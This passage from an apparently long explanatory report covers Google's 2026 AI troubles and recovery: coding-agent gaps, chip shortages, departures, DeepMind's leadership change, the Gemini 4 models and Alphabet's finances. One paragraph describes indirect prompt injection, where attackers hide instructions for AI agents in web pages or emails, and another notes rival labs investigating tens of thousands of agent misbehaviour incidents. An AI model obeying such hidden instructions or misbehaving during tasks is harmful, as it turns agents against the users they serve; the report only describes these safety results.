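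### What employees blamed

Nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous sources. Cai spoke to seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, and Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee. Some of them may also be among Bloomberg's ten sources. People who are frustrated, or whose team has lost an internal argument, have more reason to talk to reporters.

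One of Nolan's sources, a DeepMind engineer, said the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, adding that months pass before a company notices such a mistake. Google had an early sign of the problem in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Claude on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. But Gemini 3 Pro later nearly closed that gap, which may have made the problem look solved.

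A shortage of computing power was another cause. Two of Cai's sources said that limited capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left coding with too few resources. Google needed its TPU chips to train new models, run existing products and serve cloud customers, and DeepMind and the cloud division clashed over how to divide them. The full stack that helped Google in 2025 therefore had a drawback, since chips rented to customers weren't available for training Gemini. Google's own engineers often hit capacity limits when using AI in their work.

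Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were also duplicating one another's work on coding tools for developers. Former employees told Bloomberg that competing factions had slowed Brin's efforts. Some engineers also believed that people should still write important code. The 2023 merger had put Google's main AI researchers into one unit but had not settled who would build products with their models.

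The same breadth slowed releases, because Google prepares each model for search, maps, YouTube and other products, and managers of every product have a say. In *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans*, the technology writer Siegler quoted a Bloomberg report in which a former employee compared moving every department in the same direction to trying "to boil an ocean". Siegler thought bureaucracy was holding Google back in 2026, whereas in 2022 it had the technology but was afraid to release it.

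Google declined to comment on the causes Cai reported. It told Bloomberg that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models", and it acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve in coding and agents. DeepMind had already formed a coding team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, was trying to unite the company's internal coding tools.

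Google's own statements support two parts of the employees' account, the weakness in coding and the shortage of chips. The claims about factions and quarrelling leaders come only from the anonymous sources, although three news organisations heard similar things. It's harder to judge how much each cause contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic were also short of computing power at various times, so the shortage probably hurt Google most in combination with its decision to use the computing power it had for other purposes.

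### What Pichai admitted

In May, Pichai said that Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding. Investors pressed him harder on the earnings call of 22 July. *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* described his tone as unusually defensive. He said there were "many attributes on which we are still at the frontier", and again named coding and agentic coding as areas to improve. His claim about the frontier had some support, since Gemini had led several knowledge and science tests in April, and Google also counted video generation among its strengths. But customers and testers had come to care most about the tests Google was losing.

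He also gave a technical explanation, saying that the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*). Later training can only build on what the base model has learned, which may be why new data in June improved Gemini's coding so little. Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4, its "most ambitious" run yet, and Pichai said the company planned to release models in that family almost monthly.

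Saying the model was too small makes the problem sound like an engineering matter, which is more flattering than the infighting that employees described. But the two are connected, because a larger pre-training run uses more chips for longer, and somebody has to decide which other projects will go without them.

Google's business showed little sign of the trouble. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reported that search revenue was up 17% on the year before and cloud revenue up 82%. Analysts had expected cloud revenue to rise 64%. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users. Cloud customers had signed contracts for a further $514 billion, and Pichai said Google could not supply as much computing as they wanted. However, cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of Gemini's appeal because it includes income from renting chips to companies that run other models. Alphabet also raised its planned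 investment for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and its shares fell by more than 3% after the call.

### The departures

Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one week in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did two of his AlphaFold colleagues.

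The employees who spoke to Nolan gave several reasons for the departures. Rivals were offering a lot of money, and researchers hoped to join labs before those labs went public. People were frustrated at being behind and tired from working long weeks. Others objected to an April contract that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the contract in June.

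On 5 August Jeff Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean was founding a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical leaders. Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power, but Google no longer had them working on its models.

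### The change at the top of DeepMind

The same day, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of DeepMind as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, responsible for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Alphabet's shares fell 4–5%. Google said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

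Google published the two men's letters to staff (Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis put his "full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI", and that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. He said the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

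That last remark fits what Cai's sources said. Two of them reported that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, and five said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. If they are right, the new role let Hassabis, a scientist, stop running an organisation whose main product he had already delegated. It is also doubtful that the reorganisation would close the coding gap, because Kavukcuoglu was probably already in charge of the models when much of that gap opened.

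Many employees thought the change was mainly about the lab's independence. DeepMind no longer had its own chief executive, and its new senior vice-president worked at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. One engineer called the reorganisation a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed that power was moving to California. It told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

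Hassabis may well have wanted the new job, but DeepMind became less independent when he took it. The evidence for the loss of independence is stronger, because it consists of titles, reporting lines and team moves, while his wishes are known only from letters written for the occasion. The loss was not necessarily bad for Gemini. Senior people in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu to ease the conflict over chips, and a single line of command may settle arguments that had kept resources from coding.

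Hassabis ended his letter by saying that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here", having just listed infrastructure, cloud services, frontier models and applications. This is Pichai's full-stack argument. Hassabis also wrote that DeepMind's scientific research "continues to lead the world". But six months earlier he had based his case for Google on its having the deepest research bench in the industry, and some of its most famous researchers had since left.

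The events of 2026 suggest that scientific depth does not secure the lead in AI. Google was ahead on science questions in the same month that it fell far behind on agents, and its employees complained about priorities, chips and management but rarely about a shortage of ideas. Researchers also took their knowledge to OpenAI and Anthropic. Scientific depth may still help a company recover, and the researchers who stayed at Google were building Gemini 4. But when Dean and Vinyals left, Google did not immediately say what would happen to the teams that had been free to do research unrelated to Gemini.

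## Gemini 4 and the dispute over whether Google needs the lead, September to December 2026

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship that Pichai had promised for June. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, said at a conference in September that Gemini 4 was close to release, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. Google then released four models in seven weeks, including the three below.

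| Model | Released in 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Position at release | Cost per task, standard prices | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 53 (old version), 50 (version 5) | level with GPT-6 Astra | $3.98 (old version), $7.68 (version 5) | selected cybersecurity organisations |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 59 (version 5) | first, by one point | $7.76 | selected cybersecurity organisations |
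| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 61 (version 5) | third | $6.44 | the public |

### Argon and Carbon

Argon was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months. It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which put Google back among the top three labs (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). Much of the gain was in agentic work. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, Argon scored 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4%. Two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored between 59% and 64%.

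Argon was also less likely than GPT-6 Astra to make up an answer, though it answered only 50% of the questions correctly, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Argon gave a wrong answer to 15% instead of admitting that it didn't know, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 51%. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Across all the questions, Argon gave a wrong answer to about 8% and GPT-6 Astra to about 19%.

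Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, relayed a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate, and Tulsee Doshi, its head of Gemini products, said that many employees relied on the model for their hardest coding and research problems.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, with two new benchmarks and three upgraded ones. For the first time, private datasets made up most of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions. As with earlier revisions, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Harder tests had already lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 57 in April to 30 in September.

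The new version also changed the order of the models. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 53, but on version 5 Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Argon may have benefited from public test questions that resembled its training data, or the new tests may have covered more of its weaknesses. Either way, the new scores make the employees' reported doubts look more plausible.

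Google released Carbon a day after the index changed. Carbon's score of 59 put Google in first place for the first time since April, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. If version 5 of the index is no more precise than the index was in April, the two models were practically tied.

Carbon led four of the nine tests: very hard exam questions, scientific tasks, factual knowledge and automation (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). It came second on a separate index of coding agents, with 59 points to Opus 5.5's 62. That was arguably a bigger change for Google than first place overall, since the company had spent most of the year far behind on agents. Carbon was weaker on a test of office work, where xAI's Grok 4.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it.

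But Carbon was slow. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that it took more than twice as long as Argon on finance and tax tasks, according to 虎嗅网. It was also slightly less accurate on the finance tasks, scoring 67.2% to Argon's 67.7%.

### Who could use the new models

Google first gave Argon to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders and took part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. It said it would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers, who got Argon about two weeks later. Carbon also went first to a few cybersecurity organisations, with trusted partners in Google's Fairwind programme next. Google gave no date for everyone else.

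The security case for this order is that early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the model. In Google's tests, Carbon scored 88.2% at finding software vulnerabilities and 54.8% at confirming that attackers could exploit them, skills that both defenders and attackers can use. Google also had recent examples of what could go wrong. Mills noted that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security issues, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

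Google reported good results on one such risk, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or an email. With up to 15 attempts allowed, no attack on Carbon succeeded, while 8.5% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra did. Google was also more cautious than it had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to subscribers before publishing the model card.

Cost was probably another reason to limit access. Pichai told analysts that Google was developing a distilled version of Carbon, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, to serve products with a billion users. Google was also so short of computing power that it had started using other companies' data centres, so it would have been hard to offer a slow, expensive model widely even if it was safe.

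Whether Carbon put Google back in the lead depends on which models count. If every existing model counts, Carbon is included even though few people could use it. But so are rivals' unreleased models, including the GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI had scrapped, and no public ranking can show who is ahead. If only models that customers can use count, Google was still behind on 28 October, because its subscribers had Argon, which was eight points behind Opus 5.5.

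Carbon therefore showed that Google could build a model as good as any its rivals had released, which many people had doubted in August, but not that it could offer such a model at scale. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that OpenAI and Anthropic might have something better by the time Carbon reached the public. By 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it on the index, so Carbon was first for less than three weeks.

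### Neon

Anyone could use Neon from its first day through Google's API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Neon scored 61, just above Carbon, which Artificial Analysis now put at 60, but it took about 21 minutes per task instead of 36 (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)). Neon used more tokens than Carbon, but it cost about 17% less per task because Google had cut the price of tokens by a quarter.

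Neon also caught up with Anthropic in coding. It scored 59 on the coding-agent index, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58. The average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis tested each model in its own company's coding tool, so the results apply to the model and the tool together. Neon's 59 isn't comparable with the 59 Carbon scored in October, because Carbon's score on this index had since fallen to 55.

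For customers, this result probably mattered more than Carbon's first place. A company choosing a coding agent could now get similar work from Google at about half the price, without waiting for an invitation. Google had matched its rivals where it had been weakest, though Neon still ranked third overall.

### The number-theory proofs

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory. One proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. Each system's class group measures how badly it fails, and the conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each kind of class group occurs.

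A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. The proof is evidence that Google kept its scientific strength after losing Jumper, Dean and Vinyals. It also fits Carbon's results, which were best in science and reasoning. But Google's science scores were also good in April 2026, when it was falling behind on agents, so the proof is weak evidence of whether Google can stay ahead with its products.

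### The case for doing without the best model

Two days after Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* that Google might never lead in language models again and that this probably didn't matter. Albergotti wrote that people would judge AI by whether it did a job and what it cost. Google already had the most popular mobile operating system, browser, email service and maps, and it could build AI features into all of them. Users wouldn't care that the models behind these features were not the best, "because they will work."

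Albergotti added that running the strongest models for so many people would be extremely expensive, and that the world probably didn't have enough computing power to do it. He was too pessimistic about the lead, which Google briefly regained 12 weeks later. But Pichai's plan to distil Carbon for a billion users supports his point about cost.

Hill-Smith, whose firm Artificial Analysis makes its living by ranking models, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic because their businesses depended so heavily on their models. He thought Google could do very well without being at the frontier, because it also earns money from applications, cloud services and chips.

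Pichai maintains that Google has to compete at the frontier. In August he told staff to stay focused on it, and DeepMind under Kavukcuoglu has released models faster than the almost monthly schedule Pichai announced in July.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Albergotti was writing about the models that run inside products. Google can make those by distilling a stronger model, so it needs a very good one even if most users never use it directly. The disagreement is about how soon Google needs it. If people are satisfied with what the best models could do six months earlier, Google can be late without much harm. But if better coding agents help a lab build its next model sooner, a six-month delay may grow.

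Pichai offered some evidence that better agents speed up Google's work. He said the Chrome, advertising and search teams had delivered 35% more code with 30% fewer errors after using Argon for a few weeks. But these are Google's own figures, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better products or faster research.

### The third-quarter results

Alphabet's results for July to September are a useful test of whether Google needs the lead. Google had no flagship model near the frontier until the last day of the quarter, when only a few organisations got access to one. If Google's business depended on having the best model, these results should have started to show the damage.

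Google's cloud growth accelerated from 82% in the second quarter to 103%, bringing the division's revenue to $30.7 billion, and its operating margin widened from 23.7% to 36.2%. Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that the Gemini app had passed one billion users and that traffic through Google's API had risen 40% in three months. Total revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.6 billion.

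These figures support Hill-Smith, but part of the cloud growth came from other companies' AI. Alphabet called sales of complete TPU systems a "meaningful contributor" to revenue growth, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described demand from AI labs and businesses as extraordinary, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Google can therefore profit from frontier AI even when other companies develop it first. Google Cloud's total revenue doesn't show how many customers chose Gemini.

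Search did worse, which counts against Albergotti's argument because he relied on Google's existing products. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, and below the 15% analysts had expected (Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Growth in clicks on Google's ads also slowed, to 8% in the quarter compared with 11% over the first nine months (Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

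A weak model is probably not the reason. Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. But Google's executives also said that queries in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of the search engine, earned less from ads than ordinary searches. A better model could make this worse in the short run by drawing more people to AI Mode.

The biggest concern was free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it invested $51.4 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, so free cash flow was −$9.1 billion (Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), down from −$5.9 billion in the second quarter. It would have been negative even without that quarter's $5.2 billion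 payment for a European Union fine.

Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter and bought back no stock. It kept its 2026 investment plan at $195 billion to $205 billion, which left $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter, and expected to invest about $300 billion in 2027. Its quarterly filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

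Google would have to spend part of that money on data centres and chips for its cloud customers and its own products even if another company had the best model. Giving up on first place would therefore probably save much less than the totals suggest. It might also free chips for cloud customers, since Google couldn't meet all the demand for its cloud services.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after Carbon took first place and Alphabet published its results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). The lead didn't outweigh the bad news, though it may have limited the fall. The analysts Gerut quoted discussed search, cash flow and cloud, but none mentioned Carbon. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, called the spending "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem."

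### Google as a fast follower

A fast follower lets other firms open a market or reach a capability first, then matches them quickly. The pioneers pay for the failed experiments and show what customers want, so the follower spends less and can win by selling a similar product more cheaply or to more people. It has to arrive before customers settle on the pioneer's product, and it needs an advantage of its own, such as cheaper production or a large existing customer base.

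Google has those advantages. Neon is a good example of the method, because it matched Claude's coding agents at about half the cost and reached people who already subscribed to Google's AI services. Google's slow start with chatbots was also partly deliberate, since it held LaMDA back while OpenAI took the risk of releasing a chatbot to the public first.

But Google's record in coding doesn't fit the definition well. Gemini was already behind Claude in March 2025, and no Gemini model caught up as a coding agent until November 2026. That is slow in an industry where leads usually last only a few months. The employees' accounts also contain no sign that Google planned the delay.

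Google also doesn't get the savings that a fast follower would. It begins its largest training runs without waiting to see what its rivals build, and it pays for basic research that others can use. In coding, it followed because it had fallen behind, and it still paid most of the costs of trying to lead.
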